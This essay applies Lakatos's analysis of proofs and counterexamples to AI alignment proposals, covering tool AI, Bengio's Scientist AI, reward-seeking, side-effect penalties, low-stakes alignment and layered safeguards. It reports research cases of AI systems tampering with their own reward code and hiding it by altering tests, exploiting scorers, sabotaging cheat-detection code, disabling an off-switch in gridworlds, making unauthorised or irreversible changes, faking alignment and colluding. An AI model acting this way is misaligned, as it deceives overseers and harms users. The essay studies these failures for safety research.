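Lakatos admits in a footnote that Pi's history is false as a record of events, since Johannes Kepler had described star-polyhedra in 1619, long before Euler. But Pi is right that the same disagreement can look like evasion by one side or word-stretching by the other. It helps to ask what people wanted the conjecture for. Euler wanted to classify solids, and a crystal inside another crystal is still a solid to classify even if Delta refuses to call it a polyhedron.

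### Safe because it isn't an agent

Many failure stories in alignment involve a system that pursues a goal and resists people who get in its way. An obvious response is that nobody has to build such a system. Holden Karnofsky, then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this case in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished an *agent*, which works out which action would best achieve some objective and takes it, from a *tool*, which does the same calculation but only shows people the result. Google Maps, for example, finds a fast route that the user can ignore. Karnofsky thought that far more powerful AI might work in the same way. An *oracle*, which only answers questions, is a similar idea.

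One can check whether a program carries out its own plans, and a program that doesn't has one fewer way of causing harm, so defining a tool as such a program isn't yet monster-barring. It becomes monster-barring if "tool" comes to mean a system that has no goals and never manipulates anyone. Tools are then safe by definition, and whenever a supposed tool misbehaves, its defender can say that it must have been an agent all along. "Tool AI is safe" would be as secure as Euler's formula under the Perfect Definition, but developers would be no closer to knowing whether their system was a tool.

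Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), partly by objecting to the comparison with Google Maps. A driver can look at a route and see whether it makes sense, but a plan for curing a disease might have thousands of consequences, most of which nobody will think to ask about. The system has to select the ones worth mentioning, which requires a good idea of what people care about. This is close to the problem in Christiano's simplest scheme, where raters approve a plan because they can't see what is wrong with it. Having a person carry out the plan doesn't help much if that person can't see the flaw either.

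The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen raised a different problem in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools are safe, people will have strong reasons to turn them into agents. A trading program that waits for a human to approve each trade will lose to one that doesn't. Agents may also become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run will learn more from the same resources.

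Branwen's forecast looks right. Developers first trained large language models to predict text, a very tool-like task, and then connected them to web browsers and code interpreters and gave them long tasks to carry out. Delta never has to face Branwen's objection. If Delta persuades the class that the picture-frame isn't a polyhedron, then it no longer refutes the theorem about polyhedra. But a theorem about tools doesn't protect people from agents if they build agents.

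### What has to follow from the training

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, revived the idea of an AI that isn't an agent. Its proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that generates theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both are supposed to account for uncertainty. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop it.

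In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of affordances (roughly, what a system can do in the world), goal-directedness and intelligence, each of which comes in degrees. They want to limit affordances and goal-directedness and make the system as intelligent as possible.

Developers can limit affordances directly, by not connecting the system to anything. Goal-directedness is harder to limit, because training may produce goals that nobody asked for. Calling the system non-agentic therefore expresses a hope about what training will achieve. Bengio (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argues that this hope is justified. Without such an argument, LawZero would be excluding counterexamples by definition, as Delta does in Lakatos's dialogue.

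A model trained to continue human writing learns what people would say, whether or not it is true. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio proposed rewriting the training data so that verified facts have a different syntax from claims that somebody made. "The bridge is safe" and "an engineer wrote that the bridge is safe" would then be different kinds of statement, and a user could ask the model about the bridge without getting an imitation of the engineer. Bengio expects that such a model might withhold what it knows but wouldn't lie.

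The training aims at the Bayesian posterior, the probability that a statement should have given the data. It is also "consequence-invariant", which *AI Safety* (2026) singles out as distinctive. Roughly, this means that the training scores a prediction without regard to its effects on the world, so the model gains nothing by making a self-fulfilling prediction.

Developers could then use this *Predictor* as a guard. If another AI system proposes installing a software patch, for example, the Predictor estimates the chance that the patch will cause harm, and the developers block it if that chance is too high. For the guard to fail badly, the Predictor would have to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio argues that such patterns are rare among the models training might start from and that training does nothing directly to encourage them. Given assumptions about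 both points, he proves that training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that allows more harm than a chosen limit.

A toy calculation shows why this is attractive. Suppose that hiding a dangerous plan requires the Predictor to make the same kind of error on 20 questions, and that each error has an independent one in ten chance. The chance of all 20 is then 10⁻²⁰. But the errors might not be independent, because if training somehow produced a model with a goal, that goal could cause all 20 at once. It also isn't enough that dangerous models are a tiny fraction of all possible models, because accurate ones are too. The risk depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training is likely to reach, so the estimate relies heavily on assumptions about training.

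Still, this is an advance on saying that the system is safe because it isn't an agent. A critic can now attack the assumption about rarity or the one about training, rather than being faced with a definition. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design will have the same kinds of alignment failure as agents, and questions whether an AI could predict the world without being able to model itself. Another critic of the original proposal pointed out that a system that predicts as though nobody will read its answers is describing a slightly different world from the one in which people read and act on them.

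The new argument also relies less on the word "agent". Bengio says that his guarantees concern goals arising within the Predictor and don't prevent anyone from using it as part of an agent. In an April 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, he argued that one could even turn the honest predictor into a capable agent without losing those guarantees. This partly answers Branwen, since developers who want agents could have them. It also removes the original reason for thinking the system safe, which was that it doesn't act. The case for safety now rests on whether the predictions are honest. Critics in the same discussion doubted that the approach would be as solid in practice and worried that it might arrive too late to matter.

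### Counting a star in two ways

Rho dislikes Delta's method because it doesn't take monsters seriously. His own example is the star-polyhedron, which Gamma calls the *urchin*, a name that comes from Kepler. Gamma sees 12 faces, each a five-pointed star whose edges pass through one another. Counted this way, the urchin has 12 vertices and 30 edges:

12 − 30 + 12 = −6

Rho sees no stars. Five triangular points stick out of each supposed star, and these are the parts of it that one can see from outside, so for him the surface consists of 60 triangles. Each has three edges and shares every edge with a neighbour, which makes 90 edges. There are 32 vertices, 12 at the tips of the spikes and 20 in the hollows between them:

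32 − 90 + 60 = 2

Rho says that the urchin is an ordinary polyhedron that satisfies Euler's formula, and that anyone who sees a counterexample needs their vision corrected. Kappa asks how Rho can tell a healthy interpretation from a sick one, and Rho can't understand how anyone could confuse them.

Rho's arithmetic is correct. Alpha is willing to accept both interpretations, but observes that one of them is still a counterexample and asks why the class should admit only the one that suits Rho. The star interpretation also has some merit. As another pupil points out, following Kepler, the triangles lie in groups of five, each group in one plane around a hidden pentagon, and someone who sees only 60 separate triangles will miss this regularity.

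In 1809 Louis Poinsot showed that some star-polyhedra violate Euler's formula, but in 1858, without acknowledging the change, he declared that it holds for every polyhedron, including star-polyhedra. Lakatos found the explanation in a casual remark at the start of the later paper, that one can reduce the whole theory to polyhedra with triangular faces. J. C. Becker changed his interpretation in the opposite direction, seeing only triangular faces in 1869 but recognising them as stars in 1874.

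### What a trained system is after

In reinforcement learning, a training program gives a system a numerical reward for good behaviour and adjusts the system so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. In a well-known failure story, the system comes to want reward. Once it is capable enough, it takes control of whatever produces the reward and stops anyone from interfering. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued for a version of this story in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022).

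Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks this misdescribes the system. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward is part of the procedure that shapes a network and isn't automatically something the network seeks. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is probably processing information about rubbish and bins at that moment, so the update strengthens whatever led it to put the rubbish away. The network may never come to care about the button. If it later realises that it could press the button itself, it needn't want to, just as someone who knows heroin would be pleasant may not want to try it.

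Turner's argument resembles Rho's treatment of the urchin, although Turner doesn't make the comparison himself. He accepts that people will build powerful systems with reinforcement learning, but redescribes the reward-seeker as an ordinary network with whatever habits its training strengthened. He doesn't conclude that such systems are safe, because the habits could still be bad. The redescription doesn't fit Christiano's simplest scheme, in which the system explicitly searches for plans with a high predicted rating. That system optimises ratings, whatever one thinks about reward in general.

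No measurement could distinguish between the two descriptions of the urchin, because both fit it equally well. Descriptions of a trained system, however, can make different predictions. For example, if a system wants reward, we would expect it to look for ways to get reward without doing the task. Several experiments bear on whether trained systems do this.

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., Anthropic, 2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In an early task, the model could earn reward by agreeing with a user's politics, and in a later one by altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. It was then given a new task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also altered the tests that would have revealed the change. A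 model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

The second number fits Turner's view, since ordinary training hadn't produced a model that sought reward whenever it could. The first, about 0.14%, fits it less well. The rate is low, but the researchers had never rewarded the model for editing its reward code, so tampering can evidently emerge from training on lesser forms of cheating, such as flattery and false checklists.

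Publicly released models also cheat, and on some tasks they do so often. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on a broader set of software tasks. One possible reason is that o3 could see the scoring code in the research tasks. When asked to speed up a program, for instance, it found and returned the correct answer that the scorer had already calculated.

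One can describe this without saying that o3 wants reward, since nobody was training it at the time and it was pursuing a score. But that would not much reassure someone worried about reward-seeking. If Turner's claim is compatible with a model that breaks into the scorer, as long as its aim is described as "the score", then the claim can survive while most of the failure story comes true, and monster-adjustment would become an evasion.

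The best evidence for Turner's account comes from *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated almost whenever it could, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

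In both cases, the same behaviour earned the same reward. If training simply produced a desire for reward, a sentence in the instructions shouldn't have made so much difference to what else the model did. This fits Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever is going on in the network when the reward arrives. Unlike Rho's redescription, Turner's suggests what developers might change to get a better result. But it doesn't show that they can ignore the original story, since the model went on cheating.

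### A story that was physically impossible

Some counterexamples should be rejected because they contain a mistake. If a pupil miscounts the edges of a cube and gets 11, V − E + F comes to 3, and the pupil should count again. Christiano found a mistake of this kind in his own failure story about imitative generalization. In that story, the model describes the world in terms of atoms and leaves out what people care about.

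After looking more closely, he realised that no AI could predict its data by simulating every atom. The data are stored on the same computer that would run the simulation, so the simulation would have to include that computer. No machine can run a complete, detailed simulation of a world that contains it.

Christiano described his relief as temporary. The AI would have to treat some parts of the world in a rougher, higher-level way, but its concepts could still be more basic than human ones, or simply alien. People would then have the same difficulty getting the information they wanted from the model, without any computer having to simulate itself. He thought this version of the counterexample could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing the scheme.

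Christiano rejected the first version of the counterexample because its story was impossible, and it would have been just as impossible if told against any proposal other than the one he was trying to protect. Delta, by contrast, rejects the picture-frame only because it breaks the formula. Christiano also tried to repair the counterexample before taking comfort from its failure, which Delta never does. Someone who stops at the first inconsistency may have refuted only a clumsy version of the story.

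### Stories that nobody can test

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that critics of AI development exploit how hard it is to show that a story about the future is impossible if it doesn't contradict itself. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that present training methods will give AI systems alien preferences, and that these systems will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

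Barnett and colleagues write that millions of people use AI systems every day and hardly ever catch one plotting against humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence, because developers trained the systems to seem friendly and many different goals could lead a system to act that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but the idea isn't worth taking seriously without some specific reason to believe it.

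In Lakatos's terms, this is a charge of monster-adjustment against the pessimists. The conjecture is now that present methods produce dangerous systems. The friendly chatbot looks like a counterexample, and Yudkowsky and Soares redescribe it as an actor. But Barnett and colleagues do something similar when the evidence points the other way. The book's online appendix lists cases of AI systems behaving badly, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues reply that this behaviour is distinctly *human*, and so supports the opposite theory.

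The commenter S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, disputes this case by case. Several models have shown an odd fascination with spirals, which is hard to call a human drive. Grok's outburst followed its developers' instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, so it can't be blamed on a hostile user. S.K. also asks why human drives should be reassuring, given what humans have done to one another. Others made the same point more simply, saying that an AI with ordinary selfish preferences could be dangerous if it were powerful enough. This seems right, so whether an AI's drives are "alien" or "human" matters less than either side implies.

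The dispute about testing is harder to settle. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of a hostile superintelligence. One reply is that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until a system is capable enough to benefit from it, so its absence today shows little. S.K. notes that no existing model would gain anything by destroying people, because none could survive without them.

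An older reply is that testability depends on which theories one is comparing. If an optimist and a pessimist disagree only about whether the last step is fatal, neither can test their view against the other's before that step. The usual answer is that a theory can be tested if it predicts that the sky is green, or if it predicts that it isn't, but not if it allows for either. Both points are fair, but the second is a stronger objection to Yudkowsky and Soares, because they say that friendly behaviour reveals little about a system's motives and then present unfriendly behaviour as support for their theory. It may be possible to justify treating the two kinds of behaviour differently, but one would have to explain what behaviour would have counted against the theory.

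None of this does much to weaken Christiano's failure stories, which only have to be plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares need more than a possible story, because they claim that catastrophe *will* follow if anyone builds superintelligent AI with present methods. Barnett and colleagues are right to ask for evidence of how likely that catastrophe is. But a developer who wants to call a system safe can't use their essay to dismiss a failure story merely because nobody has seen it happen.

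## Restricting the claim to where it holds

In exception-barring, Beta accepts a counterexample but keeps much of the conjecture by limiting it to the cases where it seems to hold. An alignment researcher does the same after admitting that a scheme fails in some situations, either by excluding those situations one at a time or by claiming only that the scheme works in a restricted setting.

### Beta's two retreats

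Beta thinks Delta's definitions are partly sensible, because they help find where the formula holds. But he objects to calling the awkward solids monsters. He also dislikes the word "counterexample", since it makes people like Gamma panic and abandon good proofs, so he calls the solids exceptions instead. He divides propositions into true ones, hopelessly false ones and "hopefully false" ones, which become true once somebody adds the right restriction.

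Beta first claims that the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels, which excludes the nested cubes and the picture-frame. He says he is sure, but when the Teacher mentions the joined tetrahedra, he adds "multiple structure" to his list of exceptions, a method called piecemeal exclusion. Lakatos reports that Lhuilier drew up a similar list in 1812–13, and that both he and his editor, Joseph Gergonne, seem to have been sure it was complete. It left out the joined tetrahedra, which Hessel noticed twenty years later.

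The Teacher objects that each item on Beta's list gets rid of a case that has just turned up, so Beta has no reason to think there are no more. This would be a fair criticism even if nobody could name another exception, but Alpha soon does. Put a small cube on top of a larger one, so that a ring of the larger cube's top face is still visible around it. This *crested cube* has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces:

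16 − 24 + 11 = 3

It has no cavity, tunnel or multiple structure.

Beta changes his approach before Alpha produces the crested cube. He notices that the class guessed the formula from cubes, pyramids and prisms, and that it started to fail when people looked at solids that aren't convex. A solid is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. So Beta makes a strategic withdrawal to the claim that all convex polyhedra satisfy the formula, much as Niels Henrik Abel restricted doubtful theorems about functions to power series.

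The Teacher has three objections. First, the safe domain may still contain exceptions. Gamma points out that his cylinder is convex, though Beta treats this as a joke. Second, the domain may be much too small. An L-shaped block, for example, isn't convex but satisfies the formula because it is a prism on a six-sided base. Third, Beta chose the domain without using the proof. He says the lemmas will obviously be true of convex polyhedra, but they once looked obviously true of all polyhedra. Cauchy's proof needs a surface that stretches flat, and many dented solids have one.

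Beta's restricted claim is true for solids with flat faces, but the Teacher objects that Beta calls it an insight when he should call it a guess.

### A general penalty instead of a list

Suppose that developers reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, and it knocks over a vase on the way. The naive conjecture was that whatever plan earns the most reward is acceptable. The developers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but then they would need penalties for breaking lamps, harming the cat and so on, and like Beta they would be listing exceptions one at a time.

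Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tried to avoid such a list. They wanted one general penalty for disrupting the world, which compares its actual state *s* with a *baseline* state *s′*:

total reward = *r* − β · *d*(*s*; *s′*)

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the actual state has departed from the baseline, and β sets how much this departure matters. They preferred a penalty to a ban because some tasks require irreversible changes. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty for the eggs. The few seconds saved by walking through a vase should not outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

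Their measure *d* is called *relative reachability*. For every possible state *x*, it asks how much less reachable *x* is from the actual state than from the baseline, and takes the average:

*d*(*s*; *s′*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

|*S*| is the number of states. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. An older measure asked only whether the agent could still get back to the baseline, so it gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

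The formula counts only losses. Krakovna and colleagues also tried a variant that counts gains too, by taking the absolute value of each difference, which is easier to use in a small example. Suppose an object on a conveyor belt can be in three states: on the belt, off the belt or gone. While the object exists, the agent can bring about any of the three. Once it is gone, only "gone" is reachable. So if the object is gone in the actual state but not in the baseline, or the other way round, two of the three states differ in reachability and *d* = 2/3. With β = 3, the agent loses 2 points for each step that this difference lasts.

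### Three baselines and what went wrong with each

The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a sushi restaurant gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. A belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal. Suppose, to simplify, that five steps remain after the customer eats. The agent loses 10 points over those steps because the dish that existed at the start is gone, so it ends with 40. If it takes the dish off the belt before the customer eats it, it keeps all 50.

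In the experiments, agents with this baseline and the relative reachability measure did take the dish away, even though this didn't get them to the goal any faster. An agent without any penalty left the dish alone most of the time. The penalty had therefore created a harmful incentive, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

The next baseline, *inaction*, is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for allowing it. In the counterexample to this baseline, a vase on the belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would be broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent loses 2 points for every further step the vase stays intact. With ten steps left, an agent that rescues the vase and leaves it alone ends with 30 points,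 while one that collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break ends with nearly 50.

This is called *offsetting*. The agents in the experiment did it under every version of the penalty that counted gains as well as losses, but avoided it under some versions that counted only losses.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli therefore introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline in *Conservative Agency* (2019), which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. With this baseline, the agent receives a single penalty of at most 2 points for rescuing the vase. Putting it back may add another 2-point penalty and earns nothing, so the agent leaves it where it is.

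The comparison has to look ahead for this to work. Just after the agent puts the vase back, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Turner and colleagues worked out how serious this is in the case of an off-switch. Their penalty measures *attainable utility*, or how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals:

penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

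*Q*ᵢ is the total reward the agent could collect under goal *i* after taking action *a*, or after doing nothing (∅). Suppose the only other goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 point a step, with later points discounted by a factor γ. People will switch the agent off unless it disables the switch within two steps. Disabling it immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing for a step is worth γ/(1 − γ), almost as much, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for escaping shutdown is the difference between these values, which is exactly 1 point. With γ = 0.996, the usual value in the experiments, a comparison with actually being shut down would have given a penalty of 250. The version of the agent that relied on the one-step comparison failed the test.

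The repair is to compare two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it pauses, with the agent doing nothing from then on in both. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later moment, and Krakovna and colleagues extended the comparison to all later moments.

Even then, Krakovna and colleagues described another counterexample, in which an agent is driving a car on a winding road and doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee over the seats is no loss compared with a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline here, but such a baseline is hard to define for tasks in general.

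The sequence looks like piecemeal exclusion, since each new baseline removes the counterexample to the previous one. But unlike Beta, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that there might be bad incentives they hadn't considered, and they separated the penalty into a baseline and a measure. Testing the combinations allowed them to trace interference and offsetting to the baseline and the problem with a hundred vases to the measure. This is closer to the Teacher's habit of asking which step of the proof has failed.

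The Teacher's worry about withdrawing too far also applies. Turner and colleagues scale their penalty and multiply it by a number λ, so that the penalty for giving up every other goal is exactly λ. In their gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent gives up all its other goals and receives a net reward of 1 − λ. If λ is greater than 1, the agent never finishes the task, which makes it safe but useless.

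### Side effects in current systems

The original methods don't scale. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is possible in a gridworld but not in an office. But the problem has become more practical, because language models now operate software for people. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), GPT-5 was given tasks on Microsoft's cloud service and deleted a virtual machine by mistake, which can't be undone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 simulated office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs. Among the runs in which the model did what the user asked, 12.8% still included such changes. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) calls this "harmful success" and points out that users may not look for damage when the task seems to have gone well.

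*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the stepwise comparison and adapts Turner and colleagues' penalty for language-model agents. It replaces the other goals with a group of overseers, which might be smaller models or simple automatic checks. Each overseer scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing or asking a human, and the penalty is the sum of the differences. This avoids calculating how well the agent could pursue each of a set of goals.

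They also stopped guessing λ in advance. After each action, their method adjusts it:

λ(next) = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, η is the size of the adjustment, and α is the rate of harm that the developers will tolerate. If α is 5%, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.95η and a harmless one lowers it by 0.05η, so the agent needs 19 harmless actions to become as bold as before. Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss settles at or below α, even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of violations came close to the target. In the programming tests, weaker overseers were restraining a stronger, deliberately misaligned model.

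The proof assumes that a sufficiently cautious agent must eventually stop causing harm. Since the most cautious agent always picks the baseline action, the baseline has to be safe. Krakovna and colleagues' car would violate this assumption if the baseline were to do nothing. The old counterexample therefore still applies, but now to a stated assumption that developers can check before they use the method.

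### When something is looking for the gap

Beta's exceptions turned up more or less by accident. The nested cubes, for example, turned up in a mineral collection. Excluding solids with cavities didn't make anyone more likely to come across a solid with a tunnel.

Yudkowsky has argued that exclusions work differently on a powerful optimiser. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website where he explained many of his ideas about alignment, describes developers who add a penalty to stop an AI from carrying out the plan it rates highest. The next-best plan may be nearly the same, changed just enough to avoid the penalty. In the article's example, an AI's goal is to make people happy, and its best plan is to give everyone heroin. If the developers forbid heroin, it might choose a slightly different drug, and if they forbid all drugs, it might alter people's brains to produce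 the same effect.

How much an incomplete list of exclusions helps depends on how the system chooses a plan. Suppose there are a million possible plans, and the 1,000 highest-scoring ones are harmful. The developers find and exclude 999 of these, or 99.9%. A system that chose at random from the remaining plans would pick the last harmful one about once in a million times, but a system that always chooses the highest-scoring plan would still pick a harmful one every time.

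Offsetting in the vase gridworld, where the agent puts the vase back on the belt, is a small example of this. The researchers designed the gridworld to see whether this would happen, but the agent found the plan on its own by looking for the most points.

The argument assumes that harmful plans score well and that the system searches hard enough to find them. If either assumption is false, a list of exclusions may be quite useful. A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, makes the second assumption false by picking at random from, say, the top 10% of plans. In the example above, it would choose the remaining harmful plan about once in 100,000 times. Even with no exclusions, it would do harm only 1% of the time, because 1,000 of the 100,000 candidates would be harmful. But it would also usually miss the best harmless plans.

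Current language-model agents are somewhere in between. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, unauthorised changes were most common when the instructions were ambiguous, which looks more like misunderstanding than a search for loopholes. They also occurred in 8.4% of runs on tasks that weren't ambiguous but contained some other trap. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) directly tested a penalty on agents that could do favours for one another. Some of these favours harmed a team that wasn't present. The penalty reduced the rate of harm among the risky favours from 43.9% to 24.1%, but the agents also did fewer of all the favours requested, 70.5% instead of 77.5%.

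If the agents had been optimising as hard as Arbital imagines, we would expect them to have replaced each penalised favour with a slightly different harmful one. The measured harm might then have hardly fallen, or the harm might have moved somewhere the researchers weren't measuring. The agents responded more like a careless colleague who has been told about a problem. An automatic check that reported errors downstream seemed to work better in one respect, since it helped agents keep doing favours in safer ways.

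This is only mild reassurance, because the same kind of model can search much harder when it has a score to pursue, as o3's behaviour in METR's research tasks suggests. An exclusion that works on an agent sorting somebody's files may not work on the same agent after developers have trained it intensively to get around obstacles. Yudkowsky seems right that a penalty will become less reliable as the system gets better at finding plans, and developers can't predict when this will happen from the penalty's success with a weaker system.

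### Settings where no single decision matters much

Christiano has tried something more like Beta's retreat to convex polyhedra. In 2021 he suggested working on *low-stakes alignment*, the special case in which no small set of decisions matters much. People then care only about a system's average performance over a long period, and its developers have time to notice bad decisions and retrain it.

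For example, if each decision can do at most a ten-thousandth of the damage that would count as a catastrophe, and the developers need to see 500 bad decisions before they can correct the system, the damage before correction is at most 5% of a catastrophe. If a single decision could cause a catastrophe, retraining would come too late. Overman and Bayati's guarantee also makes most sense in a low-stakes setting, because their method becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong, and a low average loss can still include a catastrophic one.

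The Teacher would ask whether the safe domain might still contain exceptions. It does if people can't recognise a bad decision when they see one. The 5% limit depends on the developers noticing after 500 mistakes. If they never notice, 10,000 small harms can add up to the whole catastrophe. So restricting the claim to low stakes doesn't repair the second lemma of Christiano's simplest scheme, that people can tell whether an outcome is good. He left it unrepaired on purpose, setting aside rare disasters so that he could concentrate on the problem of what to reward.

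The domain may also be too small. Many of the jobs people want AI to do involve irreversible decisions, and GPT-5's mistake with the virtual machine shows that these include fairly ordinary office work. However, developers can sometimes make a setting low-stakes, whereas Beta can't make a picture-frame fit the theorem. If there is a recent backup, deleting a virtual machine is only a nuisance. Delays, spending limits and human approval for irreversible steps also lower the stakes, though each makes the system slower or less useful.

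Christiano's restriction does better on the third objection, that the proof plays no part in choosing the domain. He excludes cases where a few decisions can do great harm before anyone reacts, and these are exactly the cases where the argument that retraining keeps a system in line fails. Beta comes to see that exception-barring can be done well or badly. It ranges from listing exceptions without looking at the proof to studying the proof carefully and drawing the boundary where it stops working. The careful version is hard to distinguish from lemma-incorporation.

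An AI system's own actions can also change the stakes, a difficulty with no parallel in geometry, where a cube stays convex whatever anyone proves about it. An assistant that only sorts email is in a low-stakes setting until it finds a password in a message. The restriction therefore has to cover everything the system *could* do, not just its assigned job. Systems capable enough to get out of a low-stakes setting are also the ones that most need the restriction.

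The Teacher nevertheless defends withdrawal as a first step. He describes mathematicians who begin with a theorem about convex polyhedra, leave the other solids for later and find a proof like Cauchy's. They then check whether the proof used each condition, discover that it didn't need convexity and extend the theorem to every solid for which the lemmas hold. He sees nothing unsound in this, provided they go back and check.

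By this standard, low-stakes alignment is a reasonable place to start. If somebody found a good solution, others could identify the steps that relied on low stakes and try to replace them, perhaps by training the system on simulated emergencies. If nobody can solve the low-stakes problem, there is little hope for the general one, which includes it. The danger is that a developer with a solution for the restricted setting will use it elsewhere. That mistake would be harder to correct than the wrong number a mathematician gets by applying a theorem about convex solids to a picture-frame.

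### Combining schemes that fail in different places

A pupil called Sigma thinks that some theorems are true in principle but "admit restrictions or exceptions in certain cases". Delta and Alpha, who rarely agree, both reject this view because they think it would lead to chaos. In mathematics they are right, since a universal claim with an exception is false. An engineer, however, can accept that every safeguard sometimes fails and use several at once, a policy known as *defence in depth*.

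If scheme A fails in one set of situations and scheme B in another, and either alone prevents disaster when it works, the combination fails only where the two sets overlap. People often picture this as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, in which an accident happens only when the holes line up.

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compare a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. The single safeguard leaves a 1% risk. The ten leave a risk of only 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent, but a 10% risk if they all fail in the same situations, because nine of them then add no protection.

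Even a small overlap in failures matters. Suppose each of the ten safeguards still fails 10% of the time, but in 2% of cases some shared condition makes them all fail. The total risk is then about 2%, twice that of the single good safeguard, and adding another hundred of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

Dung and Mai therefore examined which conditions might cause several alignment techniques to fail together. They chose seven techniques, three of which need relatively few resources: training a model on human feedback, training it on feedback from another AI that follows written principles, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model (weak-to-strong training). A fourth, *representation engineering*, finds patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alters them. The other three are debate, iterated amplification and Bengio's Scientist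 AI.

| Condition | Techniques it may defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the extra cost of safety | Amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Systems begin pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
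| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Checking work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training generalises in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

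The three cheap techniques share nearly all their weaknesses, so combining them adds much less safety than one would expect from three techniques. This is worrying because they fit easily into how companies already train models. Scientist AI and amplification have fewer weaknesses but cost more, and Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to develop them than companies afraid of falling behind. They mainly propose that companies combine debate, which could expose a system pretending to be aligned, with representation engineering, which doesn't require checking to be easy or AI systems to refuse to collude.

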